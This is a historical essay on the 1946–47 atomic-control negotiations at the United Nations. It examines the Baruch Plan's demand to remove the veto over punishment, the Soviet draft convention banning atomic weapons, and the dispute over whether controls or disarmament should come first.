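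Gromyko defended the Security Council's control over every decision by arguing that the countries that would have to fight must be unanimous. But that argument supports a veto only over military sanctions, not over whether an inspector may enter a factory or whether a reactor's licence is suspended. A great power that could block such decisions in the Council could halt inspection on its own territory even when no one had proposed using force.

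Gromyko accepted that violators might face international punishment. The Soviet draft convention relied on each state to punish violations under its own laws, and some delegates thought this was the only punishment the Soviets proposed. On 31 July Gromyko called that a misinterpretation. According to the Ashburton Guardian's *Atomic Energy Control* (1946), a New Zealand press report, he said that the Soviet plan presupposed action by the Security Council and, if necessary, sanctions. The Soviet and American governments therefore agreed that the Council should be able to punish a violator. But under the Soviet version, a permanent member could veto punishment of itself or of any state it chose to protect.

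### Counting the votes

On paper, the American proposal would have applied equally to all five permanent members, but its practical effect depended on how the Council was likely to vote. Without the veto, if a penalty still needed the usual seven of eleven votes, its opponents would have had to keep five members from voting for it.

In 1946 the Soviet Union had one dependable ally on the Council, Poland. The other nine members were the United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands. To block a penalty, Moscow would have needed three of those nine as well as Poland. If the four other permanent members all favoured the penalty, they would have needed the votes of three of the six elected members, or two under the simple majority that Leahy had recommended.

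The United States was much safer. If Britain, France and China supported it, it would have needed only one elected member to block any penalty against it. Washington was therefore giving up a veto it was unlikely to need, while Moscow would have lost its only reliable protection in the Council.

The atomic treaty could have included a narrower exception to the veto, requiring an accused state to abstain from the vote on its own punishment. The Soviet Union could then still have vetoed the punishment of Poland, and the United States that of Britain, but neither could have vetoed its own. This would not have reassured Moscow much, since the Soviet Union was the state most likely to be accused.

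The majority was not automatic, however. In November 1946 Acheson doubted that all ten of the governments Baruch was counting on agreed with him, and had definite information that the British did not. Voting for a draft report is also easier than voting for sanctions that might lead to war. But the Soviet government would have had to rely on such hesitations for its security.

### Whether the veto mattered at all

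Some Americans, including the newspaper columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce until September 1946, argued that the veto was irrelevant to a major violation. If a great power broke the treaty and started building bombs, the others would have to choose between going to war and letting it continue, however the Security Council voted.

Acheson held the same view inside the government. His department had been wary of the subject from the beginning. In late June, Doyle advised him in *Memorandum by Mr. James E. Doyle* (1946) to keep the talks to the functions of the Authority, and thought it unwise to move on to enforcement yet. On 2 November Acheson explained his thinking to John Ross, an adviser to the American delegation at the General Assembly, who recorded it in *Memorandum of Conversation* (1946).

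Acheson said that no sanction was automatic, because the world had no marshal or sheriff to enforce the law. Everyone in the United States had the Soviet Union in mind as the violator. If it broke the treaty, he expected the other countries to divide almost at once into two blocs, with Eastern Europe, India and probably China on the Soviet side, and Britain, Canada, Western Europe and probably Latin America on the American side. The blocs would be roughly equal in power, and the result would be war, as it would be without a treaty. The United Nations forces envisaged in the Charter would be useless against a major power. He called the talk of enforcement "really paper talk" and said that Baruch had led the government into an insoluble problem.

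TIME argued in December that a nation immoral enough to commit a major violation would probably also refuse its punishment, whatever it had signed.

The objection is hard to answer in the case Acheson described. The governments that opposed the Soviet Union would not have called off a war because of its vote, and outvoting it in the Council would not have given them more troops. But Acheson had chosen the most extreme case. A veto could affect what happened if a small country seized an atomic plant under a great power's protection. Other governments might be willing to blockade or invade the small country with the Council's authority, but not in defiance of a great power's lawful veto.

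Nobody would start a world war over a smaller violation, such as turning inspectors away or running a dangerous laboratory without a licence. The only realistic response would be a limited penalty, imposed early and routinely. If a veto blocked every such penalty, a state could commit a series of small violations and be close to a bomb by the time the others considered war. Baruch's list treated some of these acts as serious offences, including wilful interference with the Authority. But an independent Authority could have dealt with many of them by suspending licences or withholding material, without the great powers giving up their veto over war.

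Baruch's answer to Hancock's worry about inaction was a commitment made in advance, which might also have changed how governments behaved in a crisis. A government that wanted to act could have told its parliament that a treaty required it to. One that preferred to wait would have had to break its word, whereas a veto would have given it a legal excuse. The Korean War offers some evidence that the Council's authority mattered. In June 1950 the Soviet delegate was boycotting the Council and so could not veto its call to help South Korea. More than a dozen countries sent troops to fight beside the Americans.

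If the veto was irrelevant, the Soviet Union would also have lost nothing by agreeing to remove it. Moscow presumably saw some value in denying a hostile coalition the legal authority of the United Nations, and the Americans saw some value in having that authority. Acheson thought that a treaty was worth having if it helped a little, and that the government obviously had to set up some enforcement system but should not rely on it too heavily.

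The demand to remove the veto was therefore useful mainly against protected small states and limited violations, and much less so against the Soviet Union, which worried Baruch most. Members of his own staff seem to have reached a similar conclusion by November. According to Ross, Acheson said that one of them, Herbert Bayard Swope, was sick of both sanctions and the veto and wanted to get away from them. The staff were looking for an alternative in Article 51, perhaps by making self-defence an obligation as well as a right. Acheson did not think the idea very important.

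### Molotov's proposals and Stalin's replies

The Soviet position began to change in October. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientist advising the Soviet delegation, wrote to Molotov and Beria on 12 October to complain that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense". He thought the Soviet case was weak because it seemed to oppose verification and control altogether. The letter and the exchanges that followed appear in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which introduces a collection of cables from Stalin's personal archive.

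On 27 October Molotov, who was in New York for the General Assembly, cabled Stalin a four-point proposal on disarmament. The most important point was a ban on making and using atomic weapons. The next day Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. Molotov presented the four points to the Assembly on 29 October and condemned the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. He warned that the other side might also find atomic bombs, "and perhaps something else".

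American delegates attacked the proposal because it did not mention international control. On 7 November Molotov asked Stalin to let him add a fifth point, which would create permanent international control within the Security Council system, with special bodies for inspection. Stalin agreed on 9 November, asking only that inspection of general disarmament be kept separate from inspection of atomic energy, because he regarded the first as temporary and the second as permanent. He approved a slightly revised version later that month.

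In early December the United States submitted its own draft resolution on disarmament. Molotov recommended accepting it as a basis, with changes that would press the Council to work faster on removing atomic weapons from national arsenals. Stalin approved on 3 December. He told Molotov to insist on certain wording but advised against proposing additions, which he expected to fail.

The cables show that both men attended closely to the details of the Soviet position. The Wilson Center warns that this does not mean they thought an agreement was possible or even desirable, since they also wanted to deny the United States any political advantage from its monopoly. But whatever its purpose, the new position differed from the one Gromyko had taken in July.

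### The resolution of 14 December

The General Assembly adopted the resolution unanimously on 14 December 1946. It called for treaties that would ban atomic weapons and create an international system of control and inspection. The system would operate "within the framework of the Security Council", as the Soviet Union wanted, but through special bodies that would "derive their powers and status" from the treaties establishing them, as the United States wanted.

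This second phrase mattered because a treaty that gave a control body its powers could also let it decide by majority, and no permanent member could then use its Charter veto to stop an inspection. Kihss reported that during the Assembly's debates Molotov had endorsed removing the veto from day-to-day operations. This was a real concession, because in July Gromyko had refused to accept an autonomous body under any circumstances.

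Truman drew the same conclusion in his report to Congress of 5 February 1947 (Truman Library, 1947). He wrote that the Assembly had for the first time agreed unanimously on a system of control and inspection "not subject to any veto in its operations", but that the problem of enforcement was still unresolved.

The two governments could agree on the Assembly's text because it did not address the point they disagreed on most. The Assembly had not mentioned punishment or the veto, and it had not decided who would rule that a violation had occurred or whether the Council could overturn the control body's decisions. It did urge faster progress on the agreements to supply the Council with troops.

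### How Baruch forced a vote

While Molotov was negotiating in the Assembly, Baruch was preparing to force a decision in the Commission. In October he had asked Truman, Byrnes and Acheson whether the United States should press for a vote. Acheson wondered whether it might be better to spend another thirty to ninety days studying each step of atomic production, to give a scientific basis for judging whether the differences could be reconciled. His assistant Herbert Marks argued strongly for a showdown. The officials in Acheson's office that day broadly agreed that Baruch should have his vote, but to take stock rather than to make a final break.

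On 8 November Hancock and Franklin Lindsay, another member of Baruch's staff, discussed the form of the report with Acheson, who wanted to treat it as an interim report. They suggested a single report that the whole Commission could accept, setting out the areas of full agreement, the principles that the United States and its friends supported, and the position of the Soviet Union and Poland. The Soviet government would then not have to take a public stand against the American proposals, and might find it easier to change its mind later.

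The Commission decided on 13 November to report to the Security Council by 31 December, when some of its members would lose their seats. On 5 December Baruch presented the findings and recommendations he wanted in the report. The text that Gromyko sent to Moscow (*Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, 1946) included a clause on punishment, under which the permanent members would agree not to use their veto to protect a violator from the consequences of its acts.

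Gromyko asked for more time on 17 December. According to TIME, Baruch gave him three days, but found that only Australia and Brazil supported an immediate showdown. Britain, Canada and the Netherlands had privately expressed displeasure at American inflexibility. Baruch then accepted a Canadian amendment, his first concession in six months. Under it, the Commission would approve the principles of his proposals and send the text to its Working Committee, which would bring the wording into line with the Assembly's resolution. The amendment passed on 20 December by ten votes to none, with Poland abstaining. Gromyko said he was not taking part in the discussion.

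The concession was smaller than it looked, because the Working Committee had to adjust only passages on subjects that the Assembly's resolution also covered. The resolution did not mention punishment, so the committee did not have to change the veto clause.

By 27 December the committee had agreed on its draft findings and recommendations, except for the passages on the veto. One was a Mexican amendment barring any government from using a veto to obstruct the Authority's work or inspections. The others concerned punishment. Instead of the promise Baruch had wanted from the permanent members, the draft now stated that no legal right, "by veto or otherwise", would protect a wilful violator from the consequences.

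Neither version solved the legal problem. Under Baruch's wording, the permanent members would have kept the veto but promised not to use it, and a state that had already broken the treaty might break that promise too. Under the new wording, the violator would have had no right to protection, but the drafters did not explain how a treaty could cancel a vote that the Charter allowed. Evatt had reminded the sub-committee in July that obligations under the Charter prevailed over those under any other agreement. It was at least debatable whether that rule would have overridden a voluntary waiver of a voting right.

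### The vote of 30 December 1946

The full Commission met on 30 December at Lake Success, New York, to settle the question. Gromyko spoke first, in English instead of his usual Russian, and gave each delegate a copy of his remarks. He asked the Commission to remove the veto clause and to consider the American proposals item by item. He also complained that the draft placed the control system within the framework of the United Nations, although the Assembly had specified the framework of the Security Council.

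He then stated the Soviet concession more precisely than before. He said it was "indisputable" that control and inspection bodies should work by their own rules, which should provide for majority decisions "in appropriate cases". He did not say which cases were appropriate or who would decide. This left unclear whether majority voting would cover every inspection and licence or only routine matters, and whether it would cover a finding that a state had broken the treaty.

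Nobody at the meeting seems to have pursued this, according to Kihss's account. Baruch briefly moved that the report be adopted. The Dutch delegate suggested a separate vote on the veto clauses to make the area of agreement visible, but decided not to press for it. Such a vote would have shown how much of the report the Soviet Union was prepared to support. Andrew McNaughton of Canada thought the clauses represented the most agreement possible, and Cadogan regretted that the Soviet Union opposed even the principle that the veto should not protect violators.

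At 3:27 in the afternoon, ten members voted for the report and none against, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Oscar Lange, the Polish delegate, explained that the five great powers had not agreed on some passages, but said the Commission had done "great work" on the basic issues.

This vote took place in the Commission, where no member had a veto, though some later accounts place it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union could abstain without losing anything, because it could still block action on the report in the Council. Baruch had won a public majority for his principles, including the end of the veto over punishment, but he was no closer to a treaty. The Council returned the problem to the Commission in March 1947.

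### The offer Baruch is said to have refused in 1947

Baruch left his post on 4 January 1947, five days after the vote, which casts doubt on one account of a missed opportunity. Wu, drawing on Bechhoefer, writes that the Soviet Union proposed an amendment in 1947 that would have let the control body decide by majority "in appropriate cases", and that Baruch insisted on his original proposal. Bechhoefer thought that by exploring the amendment the Americans could have moved the discussion from the veto to the powers of the control body, a much less politically sensitive subject.

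Baruch had resigned before the offer was made to the American delegation, so he could not have refused it. But Gromyko had used almost identical wording on 30 December 1946, when Baruch was still in charge, and Baruch pressed ahead with the vote. If there was an opportunity, he passed it up then. His successors would have had to answer any later offer.

It is uncertain how much he missed. Exploring the phrase would have shown whether the Soviet Union would let inspectors act against its wishes, which mattered more to effective control than the voting rule for a war. It would not have settled the dispute over punishment. In July 1947 the Commission postponed discussion of punishment indefinitely, according to *Atomic Energy Control*, a press report in Papers Past. By then its members agreed that no state should have a veto over the control body's daily operations, but the Soviet delegates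 still insisted that only the Security Council, with its veto, could punish a violator.

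## The American sequence: controls first, bombs last

Even if the two governments had agreed on the veto, they would still have had to settle who gave up what first. Under the American plan, other countries would begin by admitting the Authority's geologists and giving it control of their uranium. The United States would go on making bombs until the controls worked and would dispose of its stock last. The Soviet draft convention reversed this order by requiring the destruction of all atomic bombs within three months.

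Baruch inherited most of the American sequence from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The consultants had added it reluctantly, under pressure from Acheson's committee.

### Uranium and thorium first

Barnard and colleagues distinguished between steps that had to follow a particular order for the plan to work and those that governments could arrange as they liked. Raw materials had to come first, so the Authority would start by surveying the world's uranium and thorium. It needed to know where the ore was before it could look for illegal mines. If it built reactors before it controlled the ore, a government could supply a secret plant from a deposit nobody else knew about.

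The technical case for this order was strong, but the order put the heaviest early burden on countries without bombs. The consultants saw that the survey would bring the Authority "face to face with the problem of access". Foreign geologists would travel in the Soviet Union while the United States still controlled all its large plants. The United States would have to admit foreign geologists too, but it already had bombs and the means to make more, so it had less to lose by revealing its ore.

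American commanders considered information about ore worth protecting. Shortly before the consultants finished their report, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1946), the heads of the armed services, advised against exchanging any information on raw materials for the time being. They also wanted satisfactory controls in place before the United States disclosed specialized technology, and wrote that progress "should not be hurried".

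The consultants did mention one early measure that would have affected the United States most. They thought the Authority might need, from its first days, a system for recording what the American production plants were doing. The Soviet Union could then have learned something about the output of Oak Ridge and Hanford while the United States learned about Soviet ore. Baruch did not repeat this suggestion in his speech of 14 June.

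### What the United States would hand over

The covering letter to the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which Acheson's committee sent to Byrnes on 17 March, lists four points at which the United States might release information (Acheson, 1946). It also describes three steps by which physical control would pass to the Authority. The two schedules roughly correspond.

| Point in the process | Information released | Control passing to the Authority |
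|---|---|---|
| Negotiation and ratification | What other governments need to judge whether the plan is workable | None |
| Governments create the Authority | Most of the remaining scientific knowledge | Production of raw materials |
| The Authority is ready to run plants | Industrial know-how | Separation plants and reactors |
| The Authority is ready to do research on explosives | How to build a bomb | Explosives |

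Under this schedule, the United States therefore made the first concession, and it could not take it back if the talks failed. Acheson estimated that the opening disclosures might save as much as a year for a nation that could otherwise arm itself within five. He doubted that any nation except Britain and Canada could work that fast, and thought a slower programme would gain little. The consultants noted that much of this information was already public. The secret part was theoretical and included almost no practical know-how.

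Acheson did not tie the end of bomb production, the date that mattered most to Moscow, to any of these points. He wrote that the plan required the United States to stop at some stage, but not necessarily at the outset or at any specific time. The government would decide later when to stop, through its constitutional processes and in light of the world situation.

### Why Acheson's committee wanted stages

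In their first draft, the consultants said almost nothing about the transition beyond the need for a raw-materials survey. They saw their task as designing a workable system, and they expected the negotiators to settle the steps towards it. When the consultants presented the draft to the committee, Bush, Conant and Groves pressed them to say more about the transition, according to Wu.

Bush based his argument on the military imbalance left by American demobilization. If the world moved to international control in a single step, the United States would lose the bomb while the Soviet Union kept its large armies.

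Acheson was more concerned about a breakdown midway. He wanted each stage to show whether other countries were "playing pool" before the next began. If the first revealed bad faith, the process would stop there. He also expected crises with the Soviet Union over matters unrelated to atomic energy, any of which might wreck the plan. He and Conant regarded even the finished system as mainly a warning device, so they did not want the United States to disarm before it was working.

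The committee disagreed about how much detail to give about the stages. Groves wanted them to be as explicit as possible, to show "where the American people would come out if someone suddenly doublecrossed them". Bush also wanted them to be clear, perhaps because this would help convince other nations that the United States meant to give up its monopoly. But a firm timetable would have bound the United States, and Acheson's letter left the government free to choose when to stop making bombs. The consultants eventually agreed to add a section in general terms, to give the report "the ring of reasonableness".

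They wrote the section reluctantly, because they expected someone else to do so if they refused. They had no illusions about the Soviet Union and accepted that control would have to come in orderly steps. But they thought it bad tactics to write distrust of other nations into the proposal, and they feared that a "made-in-America stamp" would prejudice those nations against it.

The published text gave Soviet officials reason to worry. To reassure American readers, the consultants promised that if the plan broke down at any time during the transition, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". The American journalist I. F. Stone warned in April that the effort might fail over the timing of the disclosures.

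### Baruch's conditions and Truman's gun

Baruch turned the consultants' loose schedule into a set of conditions. In his speech he said that governments must first agree on an adequate system of control, put it into effective operation and set up punishments for violations. Three things would then follow:

- the manufacture of atomic bombs would stop;
- existing bombs would be "disposed of pursuant to the terms of the treaty";
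- the Authority would have full information on how to produce atomic energy.

Baruch did not say how long the stages would take or what would count as an adequate system of control. He wanted the Authority's charter either to fix the stages or to set a method for moving from one to the next. He was also vague about what would happen to the bombs. Early in the speech he said the United States was ready to "proscribe and destroy this instrument", but in the formal proposal he promised only to dispose of the bombs as the treaty might direct.

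Truman was blunter in private, writing to Baruch in July that the United States should not under any circumstances "throw away our gun" until it was sure the rest of the world could not arm against it. Taken literally, this was a condition no treaty could meet. In November 1945 Truman and the leaders of Britain and Canada had warned in their joint declaration that no safeguards could guarantee that a nation bent on aggression would not make atomic weapons. The Joint Chiefs also wrote that even an inspection system that was 99 per cent effective would be no guarantee. Truman may have meant only that the risk had to be low, but neither he nor Baruch said how low.

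### Who would decide that a stage was complete

The General Assembly's clause on stages referred to the Commission's own work. The State Department's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946), which record a discussion between Baruch's team and American military representatives on 22 August, show how the Americans came to apply the clause to the Authority. Admiral Turner recalled that Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a leading Republican on foreign policy, asked for clarification when he saw the Assembly's resolution. Byrnes then declared that governments would set up the Authority in separate stages, which would keep a balance of security among them. Turner believed that the November declaration had already said this, but that declaration used the same wording as the Assembly's clause.

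Turner also pointed out that the United States had made no definite commitment to destroy its bombs, although the public seemed to think it had. He wanted the Joint Chiefs' opinion before anyone made one. General Ridgway favored disposing of the bombs only after every nation had proved its good faith through every stage. Hancock saw a difficulty with this, because the United States could not be the only judge. The treaty would have to specify the conditions in detail and who would decide whether governments had met them. He thought the decision would probably fall to the Authority.

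General Kenney suggested the Military Staff Committee, in which officers of the five permanent members advised the Security Council. He saw an advantage in the committee reporting to the Council, because the United States would keep its veto. Eberstadt thought the idea very good, at least for certain kinds of conditions. Two months after Baruch had asked the great powers to give up their veto over punishment, some of his colleagues were considering a veto over the steps that would lead to American disarmament. The Soviet Union would have had the same veto, but could have used it only to delay the concessions it wanted.

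Groves thought the committee would have to rely on the Authority's evidence, since only the Authority would understand the technical questions. He also gave the only estimate of how long the process might take, which was at least five years even if the stages overlapped.

Under the majority plan in the Commission's first report, the treaty would contain a schedule of steps, and the Commission would supervise the transition and decide when one stage was complete and another could begin. No member had a veto in the Commission, so the United States could not have held up a stage alone. But it could have done so with a majority, and most members had sided with Washington in every important vote. The Soviet Union had no comparable way to make the United States proceed.

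The majority never settled the date for eliminating atomic weapons. In 1947 its members said this should happen once the safeguards in operation clearly gave every participating state security, which left the Commission to judge what "security" meant. In 1948 the third report repeated the first report's passage on stages word for word, because the majority saw no use in adding details until governments agreed on the basic principles of control. The Soviet Union considered the date for eliminating the American bombs one of those principles.

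### Bombs and tests during the talks

The United States kept making bombs throughout the negotiations, as its sequence allowed. On 1 July 1946, twelve days after Gromyko presented the Soviet draft convention, American forces exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. They exploded another underwater later that month. *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, took the tests as proof that the United States wanted to perfect atomic weapons rather than limit them.

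Neither government had promised to pause its weapons work during the negotiations. Delay gave the United States time to make more bombs and the Soviet Union time to work on its first. The Soviet programme was secret, but the Americans had invited foreign observers to their bomb tests at Bikini.

### Wallace's two cards

Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, made the best-known American criticism of the sequence in a letter to Truman on 23 July. Wallace (1946), in *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*, listed the Bikini tests and the continued production of bombs among the actions that would make American talk of peace look like "lip service". He asked how Americans would feel if Russia had the bomb and they did not, and Russia had air bases within a thousand miles of their coasts.

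Wallace thought that Moscow had only two bargaining advantages in the atomic talks: the United States did not know how much uranium and thorium the Soviet Union had, or how far Soviet scientists had got. The American plan required Moscow to disclose this information at the start, before Washington had given up a bomb or a factory. Washington could then examine the information and decide whether to continue. He urged Truman to negotiate a treaty with a "definite sequence of events", so that the United States would also be bound to act at known points.

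The Department of Commerce released Wallace's letter on 18 September, when a leak seemed likely, and *Wallace Again*, a press report in Papers Past, summarized it. Wallace accepted that Moscow might prefer to stall until it had caught up in atomic weapons, but he still wanted an agreement. Truman demanded his resignation on 20 September, after a public quarrel over policy towards the Soviet Union.

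The raw-materials survey would have exposed the first card directly. It would also have put the second at risk, because geologists with access to any promising region could well have found secret mines and perhaps the plants they supplied. If the plan had collapsed after the survey, the Soviet Union could not have taken this information back, and the United States would have kept its bombs and known more about Soviet targets.

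### The American reply

Baruch met Wallace on 27 September to dispute the letter, and accounts differ on what Wallace conceded. The Charlotte News reported that Wallace admitted he had been wrong to say the plan gave other nations no assurance about when the United States would share its atomic secrets. According to the notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*, Wallace did not believe he had misinterpreted any facts. He may have conceded the point about assurances but kept his wider objection.

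On 2 October Baruch accused Wallace in the press of creating "confusion and division among our people" by failing to correct his own errors, the Harvard Crimson's *Over the Wire* reported. Wallace replied that Baruch's inflexibility had caused the impasse.

Baruch had a good answer in the text of the proposals. The survey would begin only after governments had ratified a treaty, and the treaty would set out the later stages or the means of moving between them. An early American memorandum added that the charter should state when, and on what conditions, national possession of atomic weapons would become illegal. On this reading, the United States could not learn what the Soviets had and then lawfully withdraw. It would also have released some of its own secrets before the survey started.

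But the promised timetable did not exist. At the August meeting Hancock had said that he might need specific proposals on stages within three or four weeks, yet the American delegation never gave more detail than the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Ridgway's condition that every nation must first prove its good faith at every stage was close to the open-ended judgement Wallace complained of. A treaty with fixed dates could have removed much of Wallace's objection, but the proposal Moscow had to respond to contained none.

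Baruch also argued that the United States was the only country with weapons to give up. In a speech to Freedom House in October, he asked why America alone should "make sacrifices by way of unilateral disarmament". If equality of sacrifice was necessary, he said, every country should take part. This was a fair reply to a demand that the United States destroy its bombs before any controls existed, but Wallace had asked only for a commitment to destroy them at a definite point.

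### The risk of moving first

An example with invented numbers shows why neither government wanted to go first. Suppose that a state gains V if it makes the first concession and the other side follows through, and loses L if the other side does not. If it makes no concession, it gains and loses nothing. With a probability p that the other side will follow through, the expected result of moving first is

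pV − (1 − p)L.

This is zero or better only if p is at least L/(V + L). With V = 10 and L = 30, the state needs a probability of 30/40, or 75 per cent. If it thinks the chance is only 50 per cent, it should expect to lose 10 by moving.

The same calculation applies to whichever side moves first. If the Soviet Union opened its territory first, the United States might learn its secrets and keep the bombs. The United States, if it destroyed its bombs first, could face the Soviet armies without them while a secret Soviet programme continued. The actual gains and losses were not equal for the two countries, and nobody could have measured them, but each government proposed an order that left the other to take the larger risk.

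A state that has to act must rely on its own estimate of whether the other side will keep its word. American officials may have been certain that their government would keep its word, but their certainty could not help a Soviet government that put the chance at one in two.

A state also needs more confidence if it has a good alternative. Suppose refusing is worth 4, because the state expects to have its own bomb before long. Moving first must then be worth at least 4, and the necessary probability rises to 34/40, or 85 per cent. Groves's minimum of five years made this alternative more attractive. If the stages had begun in 1947, they would have ended in 1952 at the earliest, but the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

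### What small steps could and could not divide

The two states can reduce the gamble by dividing the bargain into smaller exchanges. Suppose there are ten equal exchanges, and a state gains 1 from each if the other side follows through and loses 3 if it does not. To break even on each exchange, a state still needs a 75 per cent chance that the other side will follow through, because the gain and loss have shrunk in proportion. But a state that misjudges its partner now loses 3 instead of 30, and it learns from each exchange before it risks more.

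In the most favourable case, the first exchange would show for certain whether the partner would complete the other nine. The state would then gain the full 10 from success and lose 3 from failure, so it would need a probability of success of only 3/13, or about 23 per cent. The partner would also have a reason to comply, since it would lose the later exchanges if it cheated early.

Acheson used the same logic when he suggested watching whether others were cooperating, but he applied it mainly to other countries. A reciprocal version might have paired the survey of one Soviet region with an international account of production at Hanford, and the opening of all Soviet mines with a halt to American bomb-making. Baruch offered to yield control of American activities "to the extent required by each stage", which left room for such exchanges, but he never specified them.

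Secret sites would have been hard to divide in this way. The United States would learn little from a survey of half the Soviet Union if a bomb plant might be in the other half, so it would get most of the benefit only when the search was nearly complete. But the Soviet Union would lose a secret as soon as an inspector found it. Factories were even harder to search for than mines. According to the State Department, Groves told the August meeting that it would not be difficult to hide any of the Oak Ridge processes in one of the larger American industrial plants.

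The last bombs posed a similar problem. A country with fifty bombs can give up ten without much danger, but when it gives up its last few, a rival with two hidden bombs has a monopoly. The loss from being cheated is therefore greatest at the end, and so is the temptation to cheat. A government that planned to break the agreement could keep to it through all the early exchanges, and its partner would wrongly conclude that it could be trusted.

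The Americans at the August meeting had not decided whether any bombs should remain in the world. General Lemnitzer feared that if no international body had bombs, a nation would have more reason to acquire some and use them. Gordon replied that the world would have much longer warning once all bombs were gone and possession was illegal, because a violator would have to build one first. Kenney wanted the United States to hold a stock of bombs in trust for the Security Council. Eberstadt doubted that other nations would accept this and suggested a gradual approach. The United States would first hold the bombs as a trustee, then pass them to a United Nations force, and finally the bombs would be destroyed.

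General Cabell raised the possibility of splitting the bombs' components among several powers so that none could use them alone. Others objected that a great power might veto assembling the bombs, and that bombs in pieces would be too slow to use against a violator.

Dismantling a bomb would not have ended the danger, because its uranium or plutonium could be used in another. The majority plan therefore called for "disposal", which meant taking the bombs apart and using the material as fuel for peaceful purposes. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed an amendment that would have required finished and unfinished weapons to be destroyed but did not deal with the fuel. The American delegate argued that control of the fuel was the real issue, and the Soviet delegate refused to discuss control apart from destruction. Wu recounts that the delegates could not even agree on what "destruction" meant.

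## The Soviet sequence: ban first, controls later

Andrei Gromyko answered Baruch on 19 June 1946 with a draft treaty that reversed the American order of disarmament. *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946) is three pages long, and none of its eight articles deals with mines, factories, inspectors or an international authority.

| Article | Content |
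|---|---|
| 1 | Each state promises never to use atomic weapons, to forbid making and storing them, and to destroy its whole stock, finished and unfinished, within three months of the treaty's entry into force |
| 2 | Any breach of Article 1 is a grave international crime against humanity |
| 3 | Within six months of entry into force, each state passes laws that punish violators severely |
| 4 | The treaty has no end date |
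| 5 | Any state may join, whether or not it belongs to the United Nations |
| 6 | The treaty enters into force once the Security Council has approved it and half the signatories, including all five permanent members, have ratified it |
| 7 | From then on it binds every state, inside or outside the United Nations |
| 8 | The Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish texts are equally valid, and the Secretary-General keeps the original |

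The three months ran from the day the treaty entered into force. The Australian Delegation, United Nations, reported in its cable home that evening that they ran from signature, which would have been much harsher on the United States. Under Article 6, the American government could have signed and still kept its bombs until the Senate consented to ratification. It could also have vetoed the treaty in the Security Council. The Soviet government could likewise have stopped the treaty by refusing to ratify it or by vetoing it.

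The treaty would have banned making bombs from the day it came into force. The heaviest duty would have fallen on the United States, which would have had to destroy its stock of bombs within three months. Governments would have had six months to make bomb-building a crime under their own laws.

Article 7 was legally odd because treaties normally bind only the states that join them, and this one was written to bind countries that had never signed.

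The most important gap was in Article 1, which banned weapons but not the production of uranium-235 or plutonium. The United States could have kept Oak Ridge and Hanford running, and the Soviet Union could have built similar plants. The Soviet Union started its first plutonium production reactor in June 1948. The draft convention would have allowed that reactor, and arguably the plutonium too, until someone began making the metal into a bomb. Gromyko did not define an "unfinished" weapon, so it was unclear when plutonium would count as one.

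### The proposal for two committees

In a companion paper of the same day, *Proposal concerning the organization of the work of the Commission* (1946), Gromyko asked the Commission to set up two committees. According to the Australian cable, the first would deal with exchanging information, including technological processes, methods of industrial production, and the forms, sources and locations of raw materials. The second would look for ways to prevent the harmful use of atomic energy. It would prepare agreements such as the draft convention and consider how to police production, organize control and devise a system of sanctions.

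The first committee's agenda included the industrial know-how that Acheson's schedule held back until the Authority was ready to run plants. It also included the location of uranium ore, so in principle the Soviet Union would have had to discuss its own deposits, which it was keeping secret.

The second committee's agenda shows that the Soviet government had not ruled out controls. It wanted the Commission to discuss them, but it did not propose delaying the ban until the Commission reached a result.

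On 12 July the Commission's Working Committee instead gave control, possible conventions and sanctions to a single body, known as Committee 2, and set up separate legal and scientific committees. The American and Soviet proposals therefore came before the same delegates, who had to decide which to take up first. Evatt reported on his sub-committee's talks that day, and the first question he listed for the Commission to resolve was whether to negotiate a treaty that only outlawed the weapons or to make the ban part of a general plan of control.

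### Gromyko's case for an immediate ban

Gromyko defended the draft convention in Committee 2 on 26 July, the same week as the second American test at Bikini. According to the summary in the UN Atomic Energy Commission's records, he said everyone agreed that atomic energy should serve only peaceful purposes, and he asked how anyone could excuse producing atomic weapons in the meantime. He thought the Commission could not discuss control practically until it had recognized the need for a ban, and he called outlawing the weapons one of the first steps in establishing a control system. He said the only possible obstacle was some government's unwillingness.

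He gave a more political version of the argument on 6 August. He said the Americans treated as normal a situation in which states could make and use atomic weapons without limit, and worried only about a future aggressor, whereas he considered the present situation itself abnormal. He did not see why other countries should accept the American proposals without question and trust American good intentions.

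The Soviet complaint was reasonable. The stages in the American plan might have left the United States as the only country with bombs for five years or more, while the Soviet draft would have ended that inequality three months after ratification. The American stock was also growing, from about nine bombs in mid-1946 to about fifty in mid-1948.

But the ban would have produced less equality than it promised. The United States would have kept its plants and the people who knew how to build a bomb, so it could have rearmed faster than any other country. A treaty that let Hanford keep making plutonium would have given the Soviet Union limited protection against an American attack. The Soviet Union would have gained more politically, because the United States could no longer have lawfully held the bomb in reserve during a dispute.

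John Hancock, replying for the United States on 26 July, agreed that outlawing the weapons was of first importance and would be part of any treaty. He thought the delegates differed about timing, especially whether the ban should come before an effective system of control.

### Poison gas as a precedent

The preamble to the draft convention compared atomic weapons with poison gas and bacteriological weapons, which treaties already banned from use in war. Gromyko told Committee 2 that these precedents showed that states could outlaw weapons of mass destruction.

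Eelco van Kleffens, the Dutch delegate, drew the opposite conclusion. He said that governments had tried for centuries to forbid weapons without any means of enforcement, and with little success. His examples ran from the St Petersburg declaration of 1868 against small explosive projectiles to the rules on submarine warfare that the naval powers had agreed in London in 1930. (The declaration covers projectiles under 400 grams, although the official record quotes him as saying "over".) *Soviet's Proposal*, a report in New Zealand's Otago Daily Times, adds that he cited the bans on poisoning wells and on dum-dum bullets, which expand inside the body. He said that thirty countries had signed the 1925 protocol against gas and bacteriological warfare, yet all the major states had continued their research and had held large stocks before and during the war.

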